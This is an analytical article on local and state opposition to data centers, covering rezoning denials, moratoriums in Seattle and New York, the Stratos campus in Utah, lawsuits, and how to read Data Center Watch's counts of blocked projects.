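A packed hearing shows officials that many voters care enough to give up an evening. It works best on officials who are undecided and legally free to reject the project. In Kosciusko County, Indiana, opponents wore neon "No data center" hats to a hearing on a 550-acre site, according to WOWO's *Kosciusko County Says No To Data Center*. About 100 people watched from an overflow building and more than 350 online. The county's planning body recommended against the rezoning, and the three elected commissioners then rejected it unanimously, even though the project could have brought in more than $30 million in tax revenue, as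 Spalding reported in *Commissioners pull the plug on data center rezoning request*.

Residents who turn out can also defeat a well-funded campaign. Opponents of a data center near New Carlisle, in St. Joseph County, Indiana, faced television ads, door-to-door canvassers and many text messages with loaded poll questions. The county council still rejected the rezoning in late 2025, WVPE (2025) reported. No Republican on the council supported it, although the county's Republican chair did. Many of the opponents lived close to a huge Amazon data center already under construction, so they had a good idea of what a second one would mean.

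But a crowd has much less influence if officials believe the law leaves them no choice. About 1,100 people came to the Stratos vote in Utah, and the opponents still lost.

### Opposing a rezoning in Clinton County, Indiana

A developer wanted to build a data center on 714.55 acres of farmland in Clinton County, a rural, heavily Republican county northwest of Indianapolis. The land first had to be rezoned as light industrial. On January 6, 2026, the county's plan commission recommended approving the rezoning. Two weeks later the three county commissioners, who had the final say, rejected it 3–0.

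Clinton County commissioners refused to rezone land for a proposed data center, mainly citing harm to nearby property owners and a lack of negotiation over 14 commitments from the developer, according to Clinton County Today's *Commissioners Say ‘No’ to the Rezoning of Land for Data Center* (2026). The denial closed the application, and county rules prevent anyone from submitting a similar request for the same land for 12 months, as Clinton County Daily News reported in *Commissioners Deny Rezoning Request for Proposed Data Center*.

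The project needed a rezoning, so the commissioners were free to side with the neighbors against their own planners' advice. The residents won outright, but a developer with a better offer might try again after the 12 months end in January 2027, because the second reason was about the terms of the deal rather than the site.

Opponents can't fight a rezoning if the developer doesn't need one, as in Lansing, New York. A county can prevent this by changing its zoning rules in advance. Spencer County, in southern Indiana, no longer permits data centers in its agricultural, residential and neighborhood business zones, under its *Ordinance No. 2026-07* (2026). The ordinance also defines sites that have a power station or a high-voltage substation, which suggests that the county would prefer data centers there rather than on farmland.

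### Winning a moratorium in Seattle

A moratorium stops all new applications above a certain size, so residents don't have to fight each project separately. Its main weakness is that it seldom affects developers who have already applied.

Seattle's campaign began before there was a local project to oppose. In the fall of 2025, the climate group 350 Seattle, Seattle Troublemakers and the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America held panel discussions about data centers and the AI industry. According to Truthdig, the organizers at first expected to help communities in Central Washington, where developers had already proposed data centers.

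In April 2026, news broke that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned utility, about building five large data centers. Together they could draw 369 MW, according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*. That is about a third of the city's average electricity use. The groups could mobilize people they had met through the forums, and opponents sent the council more than 96,000 emails. Fewer people than that probably wrote, since one person can email all nine council members, but Councilmember Eddie Lin spoke of hearing from tens of thousands of residents.

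The council passed the bill in three weeks. Lin and Council President Joy Hollingsworth introduced it on May 19, a committee approved it on June 3, and the full council voted 9–0 for it on June 9, according to the Seattle City Clerk (2026). Mayor Katie Wilson signed it two days later. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle recalled that by then city leaders were "competing with each other" for the credit.

The one-year pause covers new data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, which for a data center is roughly 20 MW. The council can extend it by six months. It exempts about 30 smaller data centers already operating in the city, and each may expand by up to 20 megavolt-amperes, according to GeekWire's *‘This is Seattle’s position on AI’* (2026). The pause therefore still allows around 600 MW of growth, far more than the five projects that started the protest, though it is very unlikely that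 all 30 data centers would expand that much.

Seattle's moratorium also came too late to stop two projects. Digital Realty, which builds data centers and rents them out, applied for a six-story building downtown 11 days before the vote, when the bill was already public. An application for a nine-story project in SODO, an industrial district, also came before the pause. Together they could add nearly 100 MW to the city's peak demand (Krieg, 2026, *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center*). If both were among the original five, the pause has held back at most about 270 of the 369 MW.

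In October, 350 Seattle was urging the city's construction department to require more environmental review of the downtown building. A review could delay the project or make it less harmful, but might not stop it on its own. *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), an opinion article in The Seattle Times, dismissed the pause as symbolic. The exemptions partly support that criticism, but the other developers still can't apply.

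The rules that follow the pause will matter more. At a July 15 hearing, residents urged the council to keep the restrictions, and some wanted a complete ban. KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026) reports that the city was considering renewing the restrictions, adopting permanent regulations and banning data centers, and that officials expected to send zoning legislation to the council by early 2027.

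Other governments have paused data centers without any local project in view. Federal Way, Burien and other Washington cities passed moratoriums similar to Seattle's, as Josie reported in *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several more:

- Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium.
- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring Minnesota city.
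- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby towns.
- Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

Acting this early avoids Seattle's timing problem, because no developer has an application to protect. Few developers would wait five years to build in Independence County, so its moratorium works much like a ban.

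### How Box Elder County approved Stratos

Stratos is a proposed vast data center campus with its own gas-fired power plants in the Hansel Valley, north of the Great Salt Lake. Kevin O'Leary's company, O'Leary Digital, is developing it with the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes economic development with a military element.

About 180 people protested on the morning of the first scheduled vote, in late April 2026, and won a week's delay. When the county commissioners met at the fairgrounds on May 4, some people in the crowd were sobbing, and the crowd grew so loud that the commissioners restarted the meeting on Zoom. All three then voted for the two resolutions the project needed, according to WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*.

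The protesters had little legal leverage. Box Elder County had no rules for data centers and had never zoned large parts of its unincorporated land, so the commissioners had no rezoning to refuse. Commissioner Lee Perry maintains that they had limited power to block the project and that state leaders forced it on the county. A lawsuit may show whether the county had more choice than Perry says, but local officials took much of the pressure over a plan with powerful backers in the state government.

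The pressure still had an effect. *We pissed off a lot of people* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that many residents paid $15 each to file objections to the transfer of 1,900 acre-feet (about 620 million gallons) of water a year from a ranch to the project. The original site was nearly three times the size of Manhattan. In early June, O'Leary agreed to cut it in half after a letter from the president of the Utah Senate, according to *O'Leary Agrees to Cut Stratos Data Center Area in Half* (Utah News Dispatch, 2026).

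The Stratos project's power capacity was not halved along with its land. The developer has limited the first phase to 1.5 GW, but people involved in the project have said its generating capacity could eventually reach 9 GW, according to KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead*. Box Elder County responded with a 180-day moratorium on June 10 that exempted Stratos.

### Suing

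Opponents who sue usually argue that a public body skipped a required step or lacked the power to act, so they don't have to prove that a data center would be harmful. In July 2026 an environmental group asked a Wisconsin court to cancel a permit for a $15 billion data center because the state had not done the necessary environmental review (Farah, *Lawsuit*, 2026). In November the Center for Biological Diversity sued New Mexico's water regulator for approving hundreds of millions of gallons for the construction of Project Jupiter, a hyperscale data center. The group argues in *Lawsuit Challenges New Mexico’s OK of Water for Project Jupiter Construction* (2026) that the regulator had not given the public the required notice, hearing or chance to protest.

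The residents' suit over Stratos, filed on June 3, challenges MIDA's authority. Alliance for Better Utah's *Better Utah Takes Legal Action Against MIDA* (2026) argues that the state constitution never authorized an unelected body to control land use, taxes and public health across tens of thousands of acres. This argument goes much further than a claim about missing paperwork, because if it succeeds, the state could not fix the problem just by holding another hearing.

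A procedural victory often only delays a project, because the agency can do the missing study and approve the project again. The delay can still help opponents if it makes lenders nervous or a prospective tenant goes elsewhere. But suing is expensive, and a developer can often keep working unless a judge orders a halt. Three lawsuits over Stratos were pending on October 1, and Paul Palandjian, O'Leary Digital's chief executive, insisted then that the project was "not on hold."

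### Forcing a referendum

In a referendum, residents collect signatures to put an official decision on the ballot. This suits a project that most voters oppose but a few officials support. It takes a lot of work in a short time, and many decisions don't qualify for a referendum.

The morning after the Stratos vote, Box Elder resident Brenna Williams and other sponsors applied for a referendum. County Attorney Stephen Hadfield rejected the applications before the group, Box Elder Accountability Referendum, could put the question to voters. Utah voters can overturn a legislative decision, which makes new law, but not an administrative one, which applies existing law. The county considered both resolutions administrative, according to KSL's *Box Elder County officials rebuff effort to force ballot questions*.

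That position is consistent with the commissioners' defense of their vote. If they were only applying existing law, they had little freedom to refuse, and voters had no right to overrule them. A court ruling that they were making law would defeat the county's case against a referendum and make the commissioners' defense harder to believe.

The group sued the county in June. The case was still unresolved in October, and the question was not on the November ballot. Even if the group wins, the vote will come much later than it hoped.

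### Replacing officials

Utah's Republican primary in June gave voters another way to respond, and Perry and fellow commissioner Boyd Bingham both lost. Utah News Dispatch's *Unpacking Utah's primary upsets* reported the next day that Nathan Tueller had nearly 54 percent of the vote against Perry and Vance Smith had nearly 52 percent against Bingham. Senate President Stuart Adams, who had helped advance Stratos as head of MIDA, also lost.

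Perry told FOX 13 News, in *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties*, that the vote had cost him his seat. He said he would still have voted the same way, but would have made state leaders explain themselves in public. The campaign against the commissioners had some outside help. A Democratic firm was behind an effort to persuade rural Republicans to remove them, according to KSL's *Democratic firm behind 'Republican' campaign seeks to oust commissioners over data center* (2026). That help could have mattered in races this close, but the firm was drawing on the anger of residents who had already filled the fairgrounds.

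Elections are a slow and unreliable way to stop a particular project. The commissioners approved Stratos seven weeks before the primary, and defeating them did not cancel the approval. Axios found that Utah voters removed only some of the incumbents who had supported other disputed data centers. Data Center Watch has found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections. The defeats may have more influence on officials elsewhere who have yet to vote on a project.

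### What Box Elder County has now

On December 2, 2026, days before the moratorium was due to expire, the commissioners unanimously banned large data centers from the county's unincorporated areas. New data centers there must draw less than 10 MW of power and use less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. The commissioners also zoned the previously unzoned land, so future developers will have to go through the planning commission first. Perry, who leaves office in January, said he would have preferred to have such a law years ago, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*.

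Stratos is again exempt. Its capacity in recent plans is 7.5 GW, which is 750 times the new power limit, and its expected water use is nearly 100 times the water limit.

Opponents are now focusing on that water. On December 1, five environmental groups filed a protest with the state against the developer's revised application, which they say would take water from the shrinking Great Salt Lake. The project would consume about 987 acre-feet a year, or 880,000 gallons a day. Palandjian replied that the land consumes more than that now and that the company would publish its meter readings annually, according to KSL's *Environmental groups file challenge to Stratos data center water-use application*. A protest costs far less than a lawsuit, and the state could refuse the application or attach conditions.

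### How developers respond

Some developers withdraw their applications. Natelli Investments dropped its applications for a 250 MW data center in Wake County, North Carolina, after residents petitioned, protested and spoke at public meetings. The company blamed zoning ordinance changes that delayed construction, so the opposition may not have been the only reason. Withdrawing can also make it easier for a developer to reapply, because some counties restrict new applications only after a formal denial.

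Some companies keep pursuing a project after losing a vote. In February 2026, the commissioners of Montour County, Pennsylvania, unanimously refused to rezone more than 800 acres for Talen Energy, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania County Denies Rezoning Plan That Would Have Allowed a Data Center*. Talen said it would keep pursuing the development and "refine our plans", according to Insurance Journal's *Local Regulators Deny Rezoning Request for Pennsylvania Data Center Development* (2026).

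A developer can also look for another site, sometimes in the same county. In August, the commissioners of Posey County, Indiana, told a packed meeting that they would reject a data center on farmland near Wadesville but might approve one elsewhere, according to *Posey Commissioners say "No" to Potential Data Center* (Gibson, 2026). People near the next site would then have to start their own campaign. Fear of becoming the next site helps explain why Superior and Harpersville acted when developers showed interest in their neighbors.

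Developers often offer money or concessions before they give up on a site. Promises of tax revenue were not enough in Kosciusko or St. Joseph County. The commitments in Clinton County might have been more persuasive if the developer had negotiated them. Such offers probably work better on officials who worry about the budget than on residents who don't want to live beside a data center, whatever the developer offers.

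A developer can overcome a local ban by suing, even without a court ruling. Hill County, Texas, imposed a one-year ban on data centers in its rural areas, then rescinded it after a developer sued, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). Texas counties have very limited power over land use, which probably made the ban hard to defend. A city with full zoning powers would be in a stronger position, but a small county may settle or back down even when it has a good case, to avoid legal costs.

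A local government that rejects a specific project can also end up in court. In May 2026, after months of opposition, the supervisors of East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, unanimously rejected a 1.9 million-square-foot data center on the grounds of the former Pennhurst state hospital. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the developer planned to appeal. The township would need to defend its decision in court with reasons based on its ordinances, since a judge is unlikely to accept public opposition as a reason.

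## What is the case against a moratorium?

Opponents argue that a moratorium can drive projects away permanently, and that a state could write rules while developers keep working. Their claims about construction jobs and about towns that want a data center are well supported, but their claims about permanent jobs and national competition are weaker. Much of the dispute depends on how many developers would leave instead of waiting.

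### Who opposed New York's pause

Twenty-one organizations signed a joint memo against the three-year bill in May 2026 (Capital Region Chamber, *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium*, 2026). They included chambers of commerce, contractors, technology groups, the utility National Grid and the power company Constellation. Major construction unions began a campaign against the one-year version within hours of legislative leaders announcing it in June, Newsday (2026) reported. Several developers declined to comment or did not reply when contacted for Dalban's *New York state gets one step closer to a data center moratorium* (2026), so trade groups made most of the industry's case in public.

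Most Republican legislators voted against the moratorium, and Assemblyman Scott Gray asked Governor Hochul to veto it. Bruce Blakeman, the Republican nominee for governor, also opposed a statewide pause. In May, Hochul said, "I'm not talking about a flat-out moratorium," because she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026) reports that by late October she had made her own pause a centerpiece of her reelection campaign. President Trump accused her of acting for political reasons. The timing gives this charge some support, but it doesn't affect whether the pause is good policy.

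### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, told Dalban that his members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers. "We want these jobs," he said. Supporters of a pause often reply that the jobs are temporary, but so is most construction work. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, told Plautz (2026) in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*. A pipefitter between projects can go months without pay in a year when fewer new projects start.

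The New York Building Congress' *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) put the number of jobs at stake in the tens of thousands, which is possible only on generous assumptions. Pennsylvania's governor has proposed that each data center project there create at least 200 construction jobs. At that minimum, the 28 large New York centers in Senator Gonzalez's count would create 5,600. Reaching 20,000 would take more than 700 workers per site. A large campus can employ that many at its busiest, but developers will never build many of the 28. A pause also only postpones the work at a site unless the developer gives up.

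Permanent jobs are a much weaker argument. Even Rogers and colleagues, who see data centers as a source of skilled, well-paid work, acknowledge that one may not employ hundreds of people on-site. Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors state government, reports in its *Memo of Support* (2026) that a county development agency gave JP Morgan $77 million in subsidies for a data center in Orangeburg, near the New Jersey border, that would create one job. That count leaves out construction workers, and Orangeburg may be an extreme case, but it shows that an expensive project can create very little long-term employment.

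Gonzalez cited the high cost of each job when reporters asked about job losses. She promised the building trades other work in housing and on the grid. That may help over several years, but it does little for a worker whose next job was at a data center starting this fall.

### Tax revenue and tax breaks

Taxes are a better reason for a town to want a data center, since it adds no children to the schools and little traffic to the roads once it is running. During the June debate, Assemblyman Josh Jensen, a Rochester-area Republican, asked, "Will the tax base be built here?"

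How much a town gains in tax from a data center depends on how much of the tax it gives away and whether the company would have come without the break. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field pays $50,000 a year in property tax and a data center on it would owe $10 million. A development agency lets the company pay $3 million instead. If the company would otherwise have built elsewhere, the town and its schools gain almost $3 million a year. If it would have come anyway, because the site had a good grid connection, they give up $7 million a year. Only the company knows whether it would have built elsewhere, and it has an incentive to say it would.

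The state also exempts some data center purchases from sales tax. Hochul plans to seek a repeal, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). Sales tax matters more for a data center than for most buildings because the owner replaces expensive servers every few years. A repeal would raise more tax revenue from each data center built, but it could make New York less attractive to developers.

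Delaying a project costs far less tax revenue than losing it. If money received a year later is worth 5 percent less, a one-year pause reduces the value of a project's future taxes by about 5 percent, while losing the project eliminates that value. Even a 5 percent chance that the developer leaves therefore costs about as much, on average, as the delay.

### Would the projects go somewhere dirtier?

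Restricting data centers in one state does not reduce the demand for computing. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *State Bill of Shame* (2026) argues that such restrictions may only shift the activity elsewhere. Some environmentalists share this worry. Climate Jobs Colorado, a coalition of unions that supports climate action, opposed a bill to impose clean energy rules and other restrictions on data centers. Its director, Nate Bernstein, warned that developers might build in Wyoming and burn fossil fuels there.

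The argument is plausible for upstate New York, which gets much of its electricity from hydropower and nuclear plants. If a 300 MW center instead got its 1.75 million megawatt-hours a year from gas plants in another state, those plants would emit around 700,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, at about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour. Weaker rules can also harm people living near data centers, as the gas turbines without pollution controls in Southaven, Mississippi, show.

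But New York's dams and reactors already serve other customers. Unless someone builds new clean supply, connecting a data center will make gas plants run more in New York, just as it would in Wyoming. The state's grid operator has warned that data centers will make it harder to retire old gas plants, according to Dalban. Keeping a project in New York therefore benefits the climate much less than a comparison of the two grids suggests, unless the state also requires new renewable power, as the Legislature's bill tries to do.

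It is also uncertain how many developers would move. According to E&E News' *Trump knocks Hochul's data center moratorium*, Trump wrote that Alabama, Florida, Texas and Arizona were now seeking New York's data centers. A company still choosing a site can easily pick Texas, but one that has spent three years on New York's grid studies would have to start again in another queue, so waiting may be cheaper. TeraWulf was still preparing its Lansing project more than four months into the governor's pause.

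### Did the order halt $10 billion of projects?

Bisnow's headline said Hochul's order was "Halting $10B Of Development", but the article said much of the $10 billion was still in early planning. The figure comes from an earlier Bisnow article, *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk Puts Dozens Of Projects*, which gives no source for it. That article also reports plans to connect 51 large projects, including factories as well as data centers, to the grid by 2030, only one of which was under construction.

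The $10 billion figure is also too small to cover everything in the queue. At roughly $10 million per megawatt for the building and its power equipment, it would pay for 1,000 MW, less than a tenth of what developers have requested. The three large data centers the article describes add up to 938 MW, so the $10 billion may cover little more than those.

Two of the three also faced local opposition. One is TeraWulf's project in Lansing, where the town board has voted for a ban. The other appears to be the 300 MW proposal in Lysander, where the town adopted its own moratorium in May.

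The third, Stream Data Centers' 500 MW project in Genesee County, is the most likely to have been delayed. In June the head of the county's development agency, Mark Masse, said construction could start "in a matter of weeks" if local governments approved it. The governor's order would likely affect the project, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026). The order probably delayed part of the $10 billion, but the evidence does not show that it halted the full amount.

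### Towns that want a data center

Masse called the bill an effort to "thwart home rule and local decision making" (King (2026), in *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers*). Blakeman also wanted local governments to be free to make deals with technology companies. As recently as May, Hochul had called siting "a local decision for municipalities" (French (2026), in *New York’s governor doesn’t support statewide data center moratorium*).

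This objection has force because the pause restricts local choice in only one direction. A town's refusal still counts, but its approval may not.

Maine Governor Janet Mills vetoed a statewide moratorium in April because it would have blocked a data center at a former paper mill in Jay, a town that had struggled since the mill closed. Mills supported a temporary pause and would have signed the bill with an exemption for that site, according to the Rockefeller Institute. New York could still pass an amendment with a similar exemption for projects that their host towns had already approved.

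Supporters of a statewide pause reply that a data center can affect the grid and water supply well beyond the host town, while the town gets most of the property tax. In Genesee County, the Tonawanda Seneca Nation borders the site but has no vote on the town's decision. Some local officials also want more help from the state. William Rivera, supervisor of the town of Oneonta, which passed its own 12-month moratorium, said many local governments struggle to get information about data centers. Dan Panico, Republican supervisor of Brookhaven on Long Island, has asked state lawmakers to support a regional approach to siting.

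### The signal to other investors

A pause may also worry companies that don't plan to build data centers. A manufacturer that sees the state stop projects midway through permitting may fear that its own industry will be next, and demand a higher return before it builds in New York. Smythe Anderson of the Digital Power Network, which represents bitcoin miners and other computing companies, told King that a moratorium signals "we're not open for business here in New York." Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, said twelve months was far too long.

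Hochul responds that companies value clear rules and that once the state has set its terms, "they'll come back to New York" (WSHU, *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*, 2026). She may be right about clear rules, but her order has no fixed end date, which adds to the uncertainty she promised to remove.

Bisnow suggested that the order could undo the policies that attracted companies such as Micron, which is building a $100 billion memory chip campus in central New York. That seems unlikely in the short run. Micron had just poured the foundation, the order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, and the company can sell its chips to data centers anywhere. The order is more likely to deter smaller companies that have not yet chosen a state, but this effect is hard to measure because companies don't announce factories they decided not to build.

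New York was already at a disadvantage before the pause because its commercial electricity price is the second highest in North America, at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to figures from the real estate firm JLL cited by Bisnow. High prices may explain some of the lost investment that the moratorium's opponents will later blame on it. They also make it harder for the state to absorb another disadvantage.

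### AI progress and China

Trump has warned states that regulating AI would slow job growth and cede ground to China, the Associated Press reported. Companies train and run AI models in data centers, so a country that cannot build them fast enough may fall behind. Jason Bell of JLL called them "the plumbing" for the largest technological change of our lifetime.

This argument conflicts with the warning that projects will leave New York. If a developer builds in Texas instead, New York loses the taxes but the United States keeps the computing power. The country loses computing power only if projects are canceled, seriously delayed or moved abroad. A pause in one state that has never been a destination for the largest data centers is unlikely to cause much of that loss.

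The argument gets stronger if other states follow New York. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that supports new technologies, warned that New York could start a trend among governors, according to The National (2026). If Virginia, Texas and Georgia all stopped issuing permits, developers would have few good places left to build. The national moratorium proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would have a similar effect.

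Data centers accounted for 2.3 percent of US construction spending, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), and a one-year pause in New York could put only a fraction of that at risk. But people who worry about China are mainly concerned with military advantage and what AI may add to productivity later, which construction spending does not measure.

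### The federal position

The day after Hochul signed her order, Trump called it "a terrible decision" and claimed it had "terminated all Data Centers being built, or to be built" in the state. The order does much less than that. He described the lost taxes and jobs as "LIQUID GOLD". He has also said that communities opposing data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (quoted in Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

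Trump agrees with Hochul that data centers should cover these costs, writing in the same July post that they "must pay for their own water and power". NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that New York does not need a pause because Trump obtained a pledge from leading companies to do so. But customers and regulators would find a voluntary pledge hard to enforce.

The federal government has not overridden New York's pause. Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 seeking to preempt state AI laws, according to Beecher Local's *Hochul weighs AI regulations as Trump sets federal rules* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The order also told White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that would not override state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

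In June the Justice Department joined a lawsuit over Elon Musk's data centers near Memphis, arguing that shutting them down would endanger military operations, Bisnow reported. If judges accept that argument, it could protect other data centers that serve the military, but states would still not have to permit every new one.

### Why labor is divided

The Legislature's bill would benefit construction unions through prevailing wage rules, which stop nonunion contractors from winning work by paying less. This matters in an industry where only about 11 percent of workers belong to unions. But higher wages on future projects do not help members who need work this year. Gary LaBarbera, president of the state building trades council, opposed the pause even though he acknowledged the bill's "strong labor standards."

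Some unions objected to more than the moratorium. IBEW Local 43's *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, a letter from electrical workers in central New York, also opposed separate bills on data center subsidies and household electrification. Nadeau, by contrast, told Dalban he did not object to the rest of the June bill.

Outside construction, many unions worry more about what AI will do to their members. National Nurses United has endorsed Sanders's moratorium, and the president of the flight attendants' union wants a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law. The AFL-CIO, the federation both sides belong to, passed a resolution in June that asked for union labor and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that several AFL-CIO leaders made clear they do not support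 the Sanders plan.

Union opposition helped defeat data center bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania this year. The sponsor of a Colorado bill added tax incentives to win over the unions, but failed and withdrew the bill.

### Could New York write rules without a pause?

Many opponents of a moratorium accept that data centers need new rules. In its memo against the June bill, *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, the Business Council of New York State expected the state to require financial guarantees and community benefit agreements from very large power users. Gray pointed out that the Public Service Commission had been working on connection rules and cost sharing since February. He argued that the state has time to finish this work because a large data center takes years to connect to the grid.

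Gonzalez used the same delay to argue that a one-year pause would do developers little harm. Both arguments can be right about a project at the start of the process, which would probably still be unbuilt when the new rules were in place.

Supporters worry about what agencies will approve before new rules take effect. The New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026) presented the choice as either passing new legislation or approving more centers and risking higher bills and a strained grid. Kelles wants the state to study the combined effects of data centers before it issues more permits. Three projects might each take an acceptable amount of water from the same river but together take too much. An agency that reviews them one at a time could discover this only after approving the first two. Announcing stricter rules in advance can also cause a rush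 of applications, as developers try to qualify under the old ones.

The harm from regulating data centers after they are built depends on the rule. The state can change electricity rates after a data center opens, and the bill would apply its rate classes and renewable energy minimums to existing centers. New Jersey passed its rate law without a moratorium. A late rule is much less useful once a data center stands on a filled wetland or 300 feet from someone's bedroom. The case for a pause is therefore stronger for location, water and noise than for electricity bills.

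Dropping the pause and keeping the permanent rules would probably have satisfied Nadeau's union but not the Business Council, which also objected to the bill's "expansive and unworkable mandates".

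## Is the movement growing and winning?

Opposition to data centers has grown greatly since early 2025 and now stops far more projects. Opponents win many of their local fights, but national spending on data center construction is still rising, and most of the projects they stop were years from opening.

### What the article had to go on

In the version Truthdig published, Engelfried's evidence for growth came mostly from the June 11 call that launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Hundreds of activists joined the call. Speakers reported more than 500 member organizations, moratoriums in 13 Indiana counties, and similar policies from 25 local and tribal governments in North Carolina. Activists supplied all these numbers, and the 500 organizations are probably the signers of a letter.

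The evidence that the movement was winning consisted of New York's vote, Seattle's moratorium, pauses in a few other places such as New Orleans and Monterey Park, California, and the more than $150 billion worth of projects that opponents had "stalled or defeated" in 2025. Seth Gladstone of Food & Water Watch, who is not a neutral judge, said "we're winning." Engelfried also reported two losses, the veto of Maine's moratorium and the approval of Stratos.

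The dollar figure came from Data Center Watch, a tracker that is not part of the movement, so much of the case for "winning" depends on how accurate its numbers are.

### How fast opposition has grown

Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed at least 142 activist groups in 24 states. Rogelberg reported that the count reached 396 by the end of 2025 and 833, in 49 states, by the end of March 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported 843 groups three months later, with Hawaii the only state without one.

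The number of groups more than doubled in one quarter and rose by about 1 percent in the next. Engelfried wrote near the end of that flat quarter. But both the jump and the plateau may partly reflect how Data Center Watch searches for groups. It compiled its first report with language models and human analysts, according to the consulting firm Exponent (2025), and a better search finds groups that already existed. A Facebook page with a dozen members also counts the same as an organization with lawyers.

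Other evidence suggests that opposition kept growing after March. In national polls, opposition to local data centers rose through August. A Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter, though the signers could live anywhere.

Miquel Vila, Data Center Watch's lead analyst, told S&P Global that opposition would probably grow as long as data center expansion did. If so, some of the movement's growth is a by-product of the boom, because a developer who proposes a data center in a new county gives people there a reason to organize.

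### Data Center Watch's totals

Data Center Watch also counts projects that developers or officials have stopped or delayed amid local opposition. The figures below come from its first report, its *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, its *Q1 2026* report, and press coverage. Fortune (2026) reported the total for 2025, and TechSpot reported the figures for the latest quarter.

| Period | Blocked or delayed projects | Announced value | Average per project | Opposition groups at the end |
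|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | – | $64 billion ($18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed) | – | 142 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion | – |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion | 396 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion | 843 |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. No third-quarter figures had appeared by December 5, but the second-quarter report did not come out until late September.

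Opponents blocked or delayed 120 data center projects worth $198 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with 48 projects worth $156 billion in all of 2025. But from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, the number of blocked and delayed projects fell by 40 percent and their value by 48 percent.

The number of affected projects is a better measure of how often opponents succeed than the projects' total value, because a few enormous campuses can make up most of a quarter's total. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 affected projects were worth $98 billion. A year later, more than twice as many were worth 30 percent less in total. The average value had fallen by more than two-thirds, so opponents were affecting many more projects of ordinary size.

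The half-year total could count a project twice if opponents delayed it in February and stopped it in May, but that probably did not happen often. TechSpot says the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in the second quarter, which suggests that most were new to its list. A year earlier, the share was two-thirds of the projects Data Center Watch was tracking, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Neither share applies to the whole industry, because Data Center Watch tracks opposition and so mostly finds projects that people oppose.

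### What the totals measure

The headline totals since the first report combine blocked and delayed projects. In the first report, blocked projects made up only 28 percent of the value. At that rate, about $56 billion of the $198 billion for the first half of 2026 would have been blocked and the rest delayed, though the real split may be quite different. News reports often drop the distinction. Uko, for instance, wrote that local opposition had "blocked" the full $68 billion.

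The values also come from developers' announcements, and announcing a large project costs very little. Reyk Knuhtsen and four colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis give an extreme example in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (2026). A company called Energy Abundance announced a 5,000 MW campus, Data City, with its first 300 MW due in 2026. Its website has little besides a contact button, and satellite images show no work on the site. At roughly $10 million per megawatt, stopping Data City would add $50 billion to a tracker's total, almost three-quarters of what Data Center Watch counted in the whole second quarter, even if nobody would ever have built the campus.

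Causes are hard to separate too. Data Center Watch writes that projects stopped "amid" local opposition, which is a weaker claim than "because of" it. Exponent noted that the first report did not directly attribute every cancellation or suspension to opponents, and the tracker's own researchers also point to regulation, utilities and an aging grid. Delays are common. More than a quarter of the 110 data centers due to open in 2025 were late, according to data from the research firm Sightline in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The total could easily include projects that residents disliked but that would have been late anyway.

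Some blocked projects come back, at the same site or a new one. If a blocked data center opens 20 miles away two years later, residents near the first site have won, but the country has as many data centers as it would have had otherwise.

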